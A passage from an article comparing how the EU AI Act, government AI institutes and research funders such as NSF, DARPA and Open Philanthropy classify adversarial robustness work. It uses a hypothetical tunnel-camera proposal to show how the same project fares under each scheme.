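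A single article of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its robustness provisions cover errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and mention backups as a remedy. The article classes adversarial examples under cybersecurity, much as NSF's exclusion implied, along with poisoned data and other attempts by outsiders to change how the system behaves. But it makes developers responsible for both accidents and attacks.

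These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Once the rules apply, companies will have to pay for some robustness work to sell these systems in Europe, which will make it harder to argue that the work depends on safety-minded researchers. The amount will depend on what level of robustness regulators accept as appropriate.

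The Act has a separate rule for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, a class that by default includes any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce those risks, and must protect the models from theft and tampering. This rule has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The testing is meant to reduce large-scale harm, which is closer to Open Philanthropy's reason for funding attacks on models than to the purpose of the product rules for high-risk systems.

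### Two institutes that changed their names

The British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US government told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to work closely with industry.

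Research on jailbreaks fits the agencies' new names at least as well as the old ones. The British institute looked for jailbreaks before it was renamed and was still finding them in 2026. It dropped its work on bias but kept its work on attacks under a different label. CAISI is a partner in AI Forge. For adversarial robustness, the renaming therefore mattered less than the governments' continued concern about weapons and cyberattacks.

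### One proposal under each scheme

Suppose a university team wants to improve a camera system that detects stopped trucks in a road tunnel and closes the tunnel before other vehicles hit them. One version of the proposal addresses a pattern that someone has painted on a truck to hide it from the camera. The other addresses an unusual mixture of smoke and dust. The entries below are judgments based on each scheme's wording, not actual decisions.

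| Scheme | Painted pattern | Smoke and dust |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | Out of scope | In scope, unless the gain comes mainly from better ordinary accuracy |
| DARPA, GARD, 2019 | In scope if the defense covers a broad class of attacks | Secondary to the program's purpose |
| Cyberagentur, 2023 | Probably in scope | Probably in scope |
| Future of Life Institute | Does not automatically count | Does not automatically count |
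| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Poor fit, since missing a truck is a lack of ability | Poor fit, for the same reason |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Poor fit, unless it answers a basic question about frontier AI | Poor fit, unless it answers a basic question about frontier AI |
| DARPA, AI Forge, 2026 | In scope if it meets a national security need | Weak fit |
| NIST framework | Mainly "secure and resilient" | Mainly "valid and reliable" |
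| EU AI Act | Cybersecurity duty | Robustness duty |

The source of the threat decides the answer for NSF and largely for DARPA, and it changes the category under NIST's framework and the AI Act. It makes no difference to the three private funders. The Future of Life Institute is concerned with the scale of the harm, and a tunnel fire is not an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences also had extreme risks in mind, but the tunnel project fits their calls poorly mainly because of the kind of system and failure it studies. The team would have a better chance with both if it studied a language model that competently breaks its developer's rules.

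Some agencies care so much about the source of a threat because of their mandates. DARPA works for a military that expects enemies to attack its systems. In 2025 it also asked industry for ways to assess how vulnerable battlefield AI is to attack, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). NSF supports all academic science and can send a proposal about attackers to another program. It had no difficulty supporting adversarial robustness after it joined a national security program. Funders also consider who else will pay for the work, which probably explains Schmidt Sciences' rule on safeguards better than any view about what safety means.

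### Whether money followed the label

How a project is labeled can determine whether it is eligible for a particular call. The tunnel team could have applied to NSF's safety program in 2023 with a project on smoke but not one on paint, even if it planned to use nearly the same methods for both. This gives researchers a reason to describe their work in the funder's preferred terms, so a count of projects with "safety" in the title would be a poor measure of the amount of safety research.

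Adversarial robustness has attracted funding without the safety label. Intel described its GARD contract as a multimillion-dollar effort. NSF later announced $10.9 million for research under its safety program, which ExecutiveGov reported would be shared by 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. The largest grant NSF allowed was $1.5 million, or $375,000 a year over the maximum of four years. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026) lists AI Forge projects at $750,000 to $3 million for up to one year, so a year-long project would get two to eight times as much per year as that NSF grant.

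This comparison doesn't show that calling robustness "security" raises its funding. The two programs began three years apart, and DARPA wants unusually fast and risky projects. AI Forge divides its money among robustness, interpretability and control, and Open Philanthropy's $40 million covered 21 areas, so neither total shows how much went to robustness. GovSignals' *AI Forge* lists the program's first round as closed. A breakdown of the program's awards by subject would be better evidence, particularly if NSF also published one for its 2023 program and for the adversarial work it funded elsewhere.
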